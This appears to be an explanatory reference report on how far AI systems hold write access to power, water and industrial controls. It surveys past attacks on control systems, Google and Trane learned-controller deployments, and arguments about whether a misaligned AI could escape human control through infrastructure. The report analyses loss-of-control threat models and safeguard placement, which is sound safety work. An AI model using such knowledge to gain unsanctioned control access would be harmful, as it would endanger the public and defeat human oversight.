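# How quickly AI agents are gaining write access to physical infrastructure

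## What write access to infrastructure means

Physical infrastructure is the equipment that supplies people with power, water, heat, fuel, transport and goods. Computers run most of it by opening valves, switching circuit breakers, holding temperatures and moving goods along conveyors, usually with nobody watching each action. Write access is the ability to change what those computers do, by giving a pump a new target, sending a breaker a command or altering the program that controls either. Read access only lets its holder see the computers' data.

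Owners of infrastructure have begun to give AI systems some of this ability. How much they have given, and how much an AI system could gain without anyone's permission, matters for everyday reliability, for security, and for what researchers call loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A common reassurance is that AI lacks access to infrastructure, so even a badly behaved system could do little physical damage. Whether that is true depends on what "access" means, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how a waterworks or a power station is controlled.

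### How a control system works

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an office. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency NIST counts building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks as OT, along with factories and power stations. An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the controllers, software and networks that run one plant.

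Most of these systems work through control loops. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the setpoint, and an actuator (such as a valve, breaker or motor) acts on the process. In a closed loop, the result feeds back into the next decision. An open loop follows fixed settings regardless of the result, and in manual mode people control everything themselves. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST, and people can't reliably keep up with the fastest ones.

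Suppose a pump fills a tank that supplies water to a small town. A controller starts the pump when the water falls to 2.5 m and stops it when the water reaches 4 m. Between those depths it leaves the pump as it is, so that the motor doesn't switch on and off repeatedly around a single value. The two depths are setpoints, and the rule that ties them to the pump is the control logic. Changing a setpoint changes how much water the system holds, but changing the control logic can make the system do something nobody designed it to do, such as run the pump regardless of depth.

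The controller at a tank like this is normally a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer whose program an engineer can replace. The town's operators watch all its tanks and pumps through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. In NIST's example, a control centre collects data from its field devices at set intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send back new setpoints. SCADA suits equipment spread over long distances, such as pipelines, transmission lines and railways. A refinery on a single site more often has a supervisory computer that sends setpoints to local controllers around the plant. In both arrangements, one control loop can supply the setpoint for another, so someone who changes a number near the top can move equipment they have never seen.

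The tank also has a float switch, which rises with the water and cuts power to the pump at 4.5 m without any instruction from the PLC. The switch is an independent safety system, as are the relief valve on a boiler and the protective relay on a power line. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites use more elaborate systems, with their own sensors, logic and shut-off equipment, to bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold.

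The protection varies in how independent it is of the control system. NIST notes that designers historically kept such safety systems physically separate from the rest of the control system, but some modern designs exchange data with it and a few combine the two functions in one device. A float switch that directly cuts the pump's power works regardless of what the PLC's program contains, while one that only sends a signal to the PLC works only as long as the program acts on that signal.

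### The layers of an industrial network

Engineers usually draw an industrial network as a stack of Purdue levels, named after a reference model that a consortium around Purdue University developed in the 1990s. Sensors, pumps and valves sit at level 0, the PLC at level 1, and SCADA and the operators' screens at level 2. Level 3 holds systems for the whole site, such as the database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where staff handle planning and billing. NIST advises owners to separate the business networks from the operational ones so that problems on the business networks don't spread to the plant.

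On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which uses this model to describe where AI is used. It places predictive models "typically" at levels 0 to 3 and large language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the owner has exported from the plant. Most of the agencies' examples from the operational levels involve monitoring and advice, such as detecting early signs of machine failure, forecasting maintenance and making suggestions to operators. At level 1, however, the agencies write that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks that include balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state, which is much closer to control.

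The agencies' description depends heavily on the word "typically". It mixes established and potential uses and gives no counts, so it is informed but is not a survey. It was also a year old by December 2026.

A Purdue level shows where software runs but not what it is allowed to do. A model on the business network that is allowed to send setpoints to the tank has more power over the water than a model inside the PLC that only flags odd vibrations. Measuring access therefore requires rating the software's authority as well as recording its location.

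### Five levels of authority

The scale below was made for this reference and is not published by any standards body. CISA and its partners make a similar distinction between passive AI systems, which recommend, and active ones, which influence control directly or update control logic. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes a path from monitoring, through recommendations that engineers test in simulation, to an agent that rewrites control logic in real time. Krans and Idzikowski both work for ACS, a firm that builds industrial control systems. The scale's five levels divide the middle of that path more finely, because a machine that waits for a person's approval can go wrong in quite different ways from one that acts alone within fixed limits.

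| Level of authority | What an AI system could do at the tank | What the float switch still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See the depth and whether the pump is running, and change nothing | Overflow from ordinary faults, such as a broken depth sensor |
| Recommend | Advise the operator to stop filling at 3.5 m tonight | Overflow, if the operator follows bad advice to overfill |
| Write after human approval | Enter new start and stop depths once the operator accepts them | Overflow, if the operator accepts a bad number |
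| Write alone within fixed limits | Move the start depth between 2 and 3 m, and the stop depth between 3.5 and 4.2 m, at any hour | Overflow from ordinary faults, since the limits already keep the stop depth below 4.5 m |
| Change the limits or the control logic | Widen those limits, or replace the rule that links the depth to the pump | Overflow, provided the switch cuts the power itself and doesn't rely on the PLC |

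The entries in the right-hand column are so alike because each safety device guards only against the hazard it was designed for. The float switch prevents overflow. If a new program never starts the pump, the town drains the tank and the switch does nothing, as designed. An engineer could add a separate low-water device with its own alarm, but someone has to think of the hazard beforehand. NIST similarly describes the safety systems of large plants as a way to reduce the risk from a "previously identified event".

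When an AI system writes setpoints without human approval, fixed limits are the main safeguard, so it matters where they are enforced. If the PLC rejects any stop depth above 4.2 m, the AI system can't exceed that limit. If the limit exists only in the AI system's own software or instructions, nothing outside the system enforces it, and a single software error can both remove the limit and produce a bad setpoint.

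Human approval will often be the safer arrangement, but not always. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that requiring approval for every action loses most of the benefit of automation. They expect that in most settings this arrangement will either turn the human into "a rubber stamp" or lose out to a less safe competitor. An operator who has accepted several hundred sensible changes to the tank will probably not study the next one closely. If the approval screen accepts any number, a tired operator could let through a change that fixed limits would have blocked. The levels are therefore ordered by formal authority, which doesn't always match how dangerous they are.

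### Which AI, and by what route

The term "AI" is too broad to be much use here. CISA and its partners count even ladder logic, the conventional hand-written programming of PLCs, as a kind of AI without machine learning. By that definition, AI has controlled the tank since its PLC was installed. Two narrower terms are more useful.

A learned controller is a machine-learning system trained to run one process. At the tank, it might take in past demand, the weather and the price of electricity, and output two depths. It can get the depths wrong, but it can't read an email or open a file. An AI agent is a more general system, now usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools. An agent could manage the tank too, if someone gave it a tool that writes setpoints. What else it could do would depend on its other tools and on whose passwords it held. The list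 of outputs is a fair guide to the worst a learned controller could do, but assessing the worst case for an agent requires looking at everything its account can reach.

Publications use "agent" for both kinds of system. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an "agent" that responds to intrusions in industrial networks. It was trained on 14 days of network traffic and uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. That is serious write access, but the system is a learned controller by the definition above. The agencies' definition of an AI agent also covers systems without a language model. A headline about agents in control rooms may therefore describe a system with no general abilities.

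The access path matters as much as the type of access. It is the chain of systems and permissions through which an AI system's output can change something physical. The path is direct if software carries the output to the controller, and indirect if a person or another system stands in between. Indirect paths take several common forms.

The simplest form of indirect write access is an operator who follows an AI tool's advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the main Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that can give control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster at critical moments. Such a tool is only authorized to recommend, but its influence depends on how often staff overrule it, and they have the least time to do so at critical moments. NIST provides some precedent for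 treating such a tool as part of the control system, because it counts a monitoring system as operational technology (OT) even when a person is the only link between its sensors and any equipment.

An AI model can also affect infrastructure indirectly, when an engineer loads code it generated. Suppose a language model on an office computer drafts a new program for the tank's PLC, and an engineer copies it across. The model has no account on any controller, but it has written control logic, which belongs to the highest level of authority on the scale. Only the engineer's reading and testing keep a mistake in that program from reaching the pump.

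In the remaining form, machines respond to a signal without a person involved. A power station sets its output according to a dispatch signal, and batteries, heaters or pumps respond to a price signal that shows when electricity is cheap. If the town's waterworks fills its tank whenever the forecast price is low, the system that produces the forecast also determines when the pump runs, although it has no link to the waterworks. Because many machines can follow the same signal, an AI system with only this indirect access could in principle affect more equipment than one with full control of a single site.

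All of this concerns access that an owner grants, knowingly or not. If an intruder takes access instead, the limits that the owner set for the approved AI system may not apply. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that economic change will be slow because organisations need time to adopt a technology, but they point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through that process.

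### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AI lacks access to infrastructure can mean that it isn't connected to the controls, that it is connected but only reads data or gives advice, or that it can write to the controls but physical protection and manual operation limit the harm. Evidence against one of these claims may not disprove another.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech and the author of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is the clearest advocate of the no-connection version. According to Georgia Tech's January 2026 account of that research, Mueller argues that a misaligned AI system could escape human control only if it had a physical capability, such as robots, along with the power and infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre alone would not be enough. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND made a related but more cautious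 point in Scientific American in May 2025, writing that an AI system trying to cause human extinction would first have to gain control of key physical systems. Vermeer treats this as one of several major constraints, but doesn't say it could never happen.

Mueller is right that software needs something physical to act through, but it doesn't have to be a robot. The pump at the tank already has a computer attached, as do millions of other motors and valves. If an AI system can't control them, it is because it lacks permission or a path, and whether it does depends on the particular network. The no-connection version of the claim was already false for AI in general when the nine agencies described trained models running inside PLCs. It can still be defended only for language models and the agents built on them.

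Even in that form it depends on people keeping the two apart. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that AI companies work hard to connect their systems to the internet, and that smaller firms plug new models into every tool they can find. This argument is about the software business in general, and a waterworks is much more conservative than a start-up. But Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and has an interest in saying so. If Lee is right, though, some owners don't know which of their systems are connected, so a lack of reported connections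 doesn't show that there are none.

The best support for the advice-only version comes from practitioners. Krans and Idzikowski write that most industrial deployments of agents are still in the earliest phase, in which the agent watches conditions, flags anomalies and leaves the decision to a person. In their example, an agent notices that a machine's failures follow its cycle count rather than the calendar, and suggests a different maintenance schedule. ERCOT's description of decision support is consistent with this. Neither source presents the arrangement as permanent. Krans and Idzikowski expect agents to gain autonomy gradually, beginning with narrow processes where errors do little harm. They also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without a clear framework for how those tools may interact with critical systems. The advice-only version also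 leaves out the indirect paths, through which advice or a draft program can have the same effect as a command.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that an AI system would have to prove itself in less critical work before an organisation gave it "access to consequential decisions", so the boundary might move slowly. The paper's evidence for slow adoption in safety-critical areas comes mainly from about 50 uses of prediction about individual people, such as criminal risk scores and insurance, where most organisations still use decades-old statistical methods. It is reasonable to expect similar caution from the owner of a power station, but software that scores people and software that saves energy on pumps face different regulators and incentives, so the rate of adoption for industrial equipment has to be estimated from industrial cases.

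The same two authors make the most developed case for the bounded-harm version. They accept that AI will do more and more, and they trust the engineering around it: fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, circuit breakers that stop it at a threshold, and the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Their example of a job too fast for people is nuclear reactor control, where narrow automated tools do the quick parts and humans keep control of the whole. In a paper on robots that run on advanced AI, RAND likewise expects existing good practice for computer-controlled machines to reduce the risk, if people apply it properly.

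This version of the argument is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak or staying out of infrastructure, but it is also the hardest to establish because it has to hold at each site. The float switch limits one kind of harm at one tank. Manual operation limits more, but only while people can still do it, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills operators would need when the AI fails. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list power grids among the systems that are currently under-defended. A crew that can run one tank by hand for a weekend may not have enough people to run forty, and protection designed for a single broken sensor may not handle a fault that hits every site at once.

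## How attackers reached industrial controls without AI, 2010 to 2026

Attackers were taking over industrial controls long before AI could help them. An intruder who can rewrite a controller's program has the highest level of authority on the scale above, so past intrusions are the closest available test of the bounded-harm argument. They also provide a baseline for judging how much AI adds to an attack. If people with little skill could already open a dam's valve over the internet, an AI tool that helps someone do it adds less than it first appears to. None of the cases below has a documented AI role.

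### Attacks that took specialist knowledge

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, is the best-known case. It had reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on removable drives, since the plant's controls had no internet connection. There it altered the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Most accounts blame the United States and Israel, which have never confirmed involvement. Whoever wrote the worm knew the plant's equipment in great detail.

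On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They used stolen staff passwords to open circuit breakers through the companies' own remote access systems while operators watched the cursors move. On 17 December 2016, an attack on a substation near Kyiv cut about a fifth of the city's night-time power supply. This time software sent the breaker commands automatically, following a fixed plan, so automated attacks on a grid are older than AI agents. The security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the intruders had also tried to disable protective relays, which could have led to equipment damage when staff restored the power, but that this part of the attack failed.

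In 2017, investigators found malicious software, known as Triton, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers had entered through the office network and tried to reprogram the plant's independent safety system. According to a US indictment made public in 2022, their changes twice caused faults that led the system to shut down the plant. Staff reportedly blamed the first shutdown, in June, on a mechanical problem, so the attackers kept their access until the second, in August. The shutdowns happened because the attackers made mistakes. If their code had run as intended, the plant could have kept operating with no working safety system and no sign that anything was wrong.

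### Easier ways in

Most of the later cases needed much less preparation, and one of them may not have been an attack. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor move and the setpoint for lye, which adjusts acidity, rise more than a hundredfold. The local sheriff announced a break-in through remote-access software, and Oldsmar became the standard example of a hacker trying to poison a town. But in 2023 the FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the change, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake. Whether the cause was an intrusion or a mistake, the control software accepted a setpoint that a fixed limit would have blocked.

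On 25 November 2023, intruders took over an internet-connected controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made it display an anti-Israel message. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and partner agencies, attributes the wider campaign to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It counts at least 75 compromised devices and reports that malicious programs the group installed are still being found. Aliquippa's customers did not lose water, but about 180 households in County Mayo, Ireland, had none for two days in December 2023 after an attack on the same kind of controller.

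In January 2024, a cyberattack cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, in freezing weather. Dragos, which named the malware FrostyGoop, found that the attackers had probably entered through internet-facing network equipment and had made the heating controllers work from false measurements. On 7 April 2025, someone fully opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, western Norway, through an internet-accessible control panel with a weak password. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The dam served a fish farm and produced no electricity, which may explain why it wasn't better protected.

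### Poland, the United States and Europe's supermarkets

The attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025 was larger and better prepared. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, describes coordinated attempts against more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million people, during frost and snowstorms. At the wind and solar farms, the intruders wrecked equipment at the grid connection points. The grid operator lost remote control of the farms, but they kept generating power. At the heat and power plant, the intruders had long been inside the network and held privileged accounts, but security software blocked their destructive program when they tried to run it.

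For seven months, public reports therefore described an attack that had stopped no energy production. Then, in August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, supplying 50,000 residents. There the intruders had shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment the plant depended on. They used a kind of remote connection that, to CERT Polska's knowledge, no real attack had used before, and investigators took more than three months to work out how. Specialists disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska's evidence points to a group often called Berserk Bear, but Dragos blames Electrum, the group behind the Ukrainian power cuts, according to *OT/ICS Report* (Sivesind, 2026), a summary of Dragos's yearly review.

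The attacks in the United States had begun by March 2026, and seven US agencies published a warning about them on 7 April. The attackers, whom the agencies link to Iran, reached internet-exposed controllers in water, energy and local government. They altered or deleted control logic and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the staff. In July the agencies added that, at one site, the attackers had left the ordinary program working and overridden only the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. This took much more understanding of the process than putting a slogan on a screen at Aliquippa, although gaining access was no harder.

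The advisory names no victims and gives no total. The agencies write that the activity caused disruption and financial loss "in a few cases", but CISA (2026) left that qualification out of its press release on the July update.

In early October 2026 intruders reached the refrigeration controls of hundreds of French shops and warmed the food overnight. Similar attacks hit other countries on 2 November. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) reports freezers at 50°C in Sweden and spoiled stock at several Belgian chains. The affected controls were exposed to the internet, and many were too old to receive a fix. Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026), which promotes a seller of remote-access security, collects reports from seven countries, including 15 Carrefour stores in Belgium, 13 SuperValu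 stores in Ireland and at least 17 businesses in the Netherlands. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so it is not known whether they used AI. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) indicates some planning.

### Why the yearly counts disagree

Attacks like these become famous because their effects are visible. Surveys also include less dramatic incidents, but their totals differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

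Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training company. Of these, 22% reported an incident in their industrial systems during the past year. Half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, 40% disrupted operations and 8% put safety or reliability at risk. Only about 73 people reported incidents, so the 8% figure is based on roughly six answers.

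SANS repeated the survey in 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that the share of organizations with an incident rose to 34%, the largest yearly jump SANS has recorded. Some 72% of respondents said incidents led to downtime, and the share reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13%. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, incidents were 1.7 times as common as in 2025, although 34% is only about 1.5 times the 2025 share of 22%. The sample more than doubled, to 696, so part of the rise may come from a change in who answered. The increase is probably real, since the new sample is large, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

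Other surveys produce much higher figures. TXOne's *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) puts the share at 60%, based on responses from 200 senior executives, and Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has…* (2026) draws on 2,000 business and technology leaders. Both companies sell industrial security, but SANS has commercial ties too. OPSWAT sponsored its 2025 survey (OPSWAT, 2025), and Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* announces sponsorship of the next one. Lee contributed a comment to the 2025 survey, and Christopher used to work for Dragos.

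Money can't explain the whole gap, because two SANS surveys from 2025 also gave different results. One, conducted with OPSWAT as partner, asked about 180 people about budgets and several kinds of incident, including data loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over Half of Organizations Report Serious OT Security Incidents* reports that just 43% had had none. In Christopher's survey of 330 people, 55% knew of none. Those figures are fairly close, but the shares reporting an incident are far apart because Christopher gave people two further options. In his survey, 15% were unsure and 8% said company policy prevented them from answering, and together they outnumber the people who reported an incident.

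Counts of industrial incidents also depend on how an incident is defined. TXOne attributes 96% of such incidents to compromised office IT, and in 40% the industrial side was collateral damage. An executive would count an office break-in that stopped production, but an engineer might not. Dragos instead counts the industrial organisations hit by ransomware groups, which Sivesind puts at more than 3,300 in 2025. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026), published by Dragos, reports that such attacks rose another 11% in the third quarter of 2026. Neither figure is a share of all organisations, so neither can be compared with survey results.

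Many incidents are never counted. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks have monitoring. In 30% of its 2025 cases, the investigation began because someone suspected a problem, and the data that could have confirmed an attack usually didn't exist. Companies also classify incidents as office IT because the computers involved ran Windows, even when those computers supervised a plant. Owners do seem more aware of intrusions than they were. Security Magazine reported that 48% of respondents to SANS's 2021 survey didn't know whether intruders had compromised their organisation, and Security Magazine (2022) put the figure at 35% a year later. The 2025 figure of 15% continues that trend if the questions were comparable.

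The surveys agree much more closely on how intruders get in. Outside access leads Christopher's list, stolen credentials tie with ransomware for first place in the 2026 survey, and TXOne notes that incidents spread in 2025 without any new software built to attack industrial controls. Natanz, Kyiv, the Saudi plant and Lviv did involve such software. Aliquippa, Bremanger, the American controllers and the supermarkets had equipment that anyone on the internet could reach, and disconnecting it would have protected them regardless of the attacker's skill. Skill still matters once intruders are inside. Those who broke centrifuges or overrode safety instructions understood the industrial process, and that knowledge has been scarcer than access.

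### How long the harm lasted

| Case | How long the physical effect lasted | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz (Stuxnet), found in 2010 | Months, as centrifuges broke in batches | Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | One to six hours | Crews drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | A little over an hour | Staff restored power manually, and the attempt on the relays failed |
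| Saudi plant (Triton), 2017 | Two shutdowns | The safety controllers stopped the plant when the intruders' changes caused faults |
| Oldsmar, 2021 (disputed) | Minutes | The operator reversed the change, and the water needed a day or more to reach homes |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | No loss of water | Staff switched the station to manual |
| Lviv, 2024 | Almost two days | Very little, until engineers had restored the controllers |
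| Bremanger, 2025 | About four hours | The river could carry far more water than the valve released |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | A short outage | Operators reacted quickly and kept the heat on |
| US controllers, 2026 | Not made public | Not made public |
| European supermarkets, 2026 | Hours, but the spoiled food was a permanent loss | Technicians disconnected the units from the network |

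Only Stuxnet is known to have destroyed a large amount of machinery, and it took a state's resources. In every other listed attack with a publicly known outcome, service returned within two days or never stopped. This evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Intruders had write access, sometimes to control logic, but the systems' engineering and the people running them usually kept the damage small.

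Duration is an imperfect measure, though. One night without power can spoil the food in a freezer, and two days without heat in a Ukrainian January is dangerous for anyone old or ill. In Ukraine in 2015, power returned within hours, but the attackers had also disabled control equipment, and the power companies ran parts of their networks by hand for months. Repairs after less famous incidents can be slow too. In Christopher's 2025 survey, 19% of incidents took more than a month to fix, and the longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year.

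Attackers can disrupt physical operations without reaching a controller. The SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* notes that in many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025, attackers never touched a controller but disabled the systems that operators use to see and manage the process. Sometimes the owner stops production. IBM's *The Operational Technology Threat Landscape* describes how the steelmaker Nucor halted production at several sites in May 2025 as a precaution after a break-in on its office network. An AI system's account on a supporting server may therefore matter as much as one on a controller.

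Past attacks also can't show the worst harm that write access allows. Many of these attackers worked for governments or sympathised with them, and some may have wanted to send a message or keep a capability in reserve rather than kill people. Most hit one company or one kind of equipment at a time. The agencies don't report how many of the American victims had safety devices that worked independently of the altered controllers.

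Manual operation is the most common protection in the table, and it may be weaker than owners think. Mirko Zorz reports that in a smaller, separate SANS sample of industrial security chiefs, everyone who answered expected their plants to keep running if intruders took over the whole office network, with 62% counting on manual control for a time. Among the 696 practitioners in the main survey, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. Regular practice would show how long plants can run this way, but the security chiefs require plant managers and front-line operators to attend only 58% of their exercises.

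## Learned controllers begin to run equipment, 2016 to 2022

While intruders were breaking into some control systems, the owners of others were letting machine-learning software do part of the work. These early cases all involved learned controllers and began before AI agents built on language models came into use.

### Google's data centres, from advice to direct control

A data centre's computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Pumps, cooling towers and chillers (refrigeration machines that cool water) carry that heat away. Google began applying machine learning to this equipment around 2014 and later brought in DeepMind, its AI research company. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the building's power usage effectiveness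 (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could avoid settings likely to take the cooling system outside its operating limits.

At this stage the software only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out themselves. Google tested it at a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. The energy used for cooling fell by 40% and the PUE overhead by 15%. The overhead is the part of PUE above 1, so a site with a PUE of 1.12 would drop to about 1.10. The published graph, which covers a "typical day" of testing, shows PUE falling sharply when the recommendations start and jumping back when they stop. This is good evidence that the recommendations caused the saving, but much weaker evidence about a whole year or Google's other sites.

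The operators didn't want to stay in this role. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the recommendations had taught operators some useful habits, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. On the five-level scale it had gone from "recommend" to "write alone within fixed limits", skipping "write after human approval". This counts against the advice-only version of the claim that AI lacks access, since the operators who carried out the software's advice themselves wanted the manual step removed.

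Every five minutes, the new system went through the same cycle:

1. Software in the cloud collected a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded any combination that broke its safety constraints or whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence, and picked the one that would use the least energy.
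4. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen settings against a separate set of constraints before applying them.
5. If the AI system violated a safety constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controls would take over.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, some more independent of the AI than others. The confidence estimate comes from the same networks that choose the settings, so a badly trained network could be both wrong and confident. The fourth step doesn't have this weakness, because the local control system applies its own limits to whatever arrives from the cloud, much as the PLC in the tank example rejects any stop depth above 4.2 m.

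The reported saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. It is the reduction in kilowatts per ton, the power needed to deliver a given amount of cooling, relative to a historical baseline from before AI control, so it isn't comparable with the 40% from 2016. A twelve-month average evens out the seasons, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's contribution from repairs or changes in the computers' workload. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to extra training data, which is plausible, but other improvements at the sites could have produced much the same graph.

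Their article said that Google would widen the system's limits as the technology matured. It is hard to establish how far Google widened them, because DeepMind's researchers were still citing the same article as the reference for the system four years later. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both articles, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control to other data centres.

Sources also disagree about what kind of AI this was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions, because it could have been a more conventional form of predictive control. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does count it. Under either description, the AI had write access, because a trained model chose settings and the equipment followed them without a person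 approving each one.

### Trials in commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google next worked with Trane, a supplier of cooling equipment and building controls, to try a similar algorithm outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this work in far more detail than Google published about its own data centres. One trial was at a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

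Every five minutes, the software read 50 measurements and chose values for up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps running. It first generated as many as 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 fixed rules about permitted settings. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The average of the ten predictions (μ) served as the estimate, and their standard deviation (σ) as a measure of doubt. For an upper limit *u*, the software kept a combination only if

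μ + σ ≤ *u*

Suppose the limit on the water temperature is 45°F, and the networks predict 44°F on average with a standard deviation of 1.5°F. The sum is 45.5°F, so the software rejects the combination even though the average prediction is within the limit. From the remaining combinations, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time, it instead chose a promising combination with a less certain prediction, to learn from the result. These were small experiments on occupied buildings, using only settings that had passed both filters.

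The trials were much better designed than Google's earlier comparisons. The AI and Trane's ordinary rule-based controls ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each change of control and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Under the AI, energy use was 9% lower at the university and 13% lower at the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its own rules beforehand, so a typical building might save more. But the savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, and the trials took place as the seasons changed, so savings over a full summer could be smaller.

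The limits turned out to be harder to write than the software. Facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some rules conflicted, and when they left the software with no permitted action, control went back to the ordinary system. Engineers also loosened rules that prohibited the AI from doing useful things they had noticed the ordinary controls doing. People could change the limits but the software couldn't, so it stayed at "write alone within fixed limits".

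The AI was guaranteed to follow the 59 rules about settings, but not the 24 limits on measured results, because meeting those depended on predictions. It met the limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controls did. A few limits were so tight that neither could meet them.

Even a limit that always holds depends on an accurate sensor. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where a 45°F limit applied. The software learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still comply. This was a sensible correction, but if the sensor on the main pipe had been reading too low, the same behavior would have made the water warmer than the limit was meant to allow.

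The 2026 economics survey describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Earlier live trials that Luo and colleagues cite were smaller, covering a single office room, one floor of an office building, and the heat pumps and hot-water tanks of 20 houses. In at least one larger case, learned controllers took over the heating and ventilation of a 15,000 m² commercial building in Northern Europe in 2020, according to the 2024 review of power systems. Companies have deployed more such systems in buildings and data centres since 2025.

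### Two valves at a chemical plant

In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR tried reinforcement learning on a process more hazardous than water cooling. According to Yokogawa (2022), their software ran part of a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February. The column separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures.

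The software controlled two valves, which together affected the liquid level in the column and the use of waste heat. Conventional automation had failed at this task because rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the process, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand. The AI took over from the operators and set the valve openings directly, whereas Google's system chose setpoints for other controllers to follow. Both systems had the same level of authority, "write alone within fixed limits".

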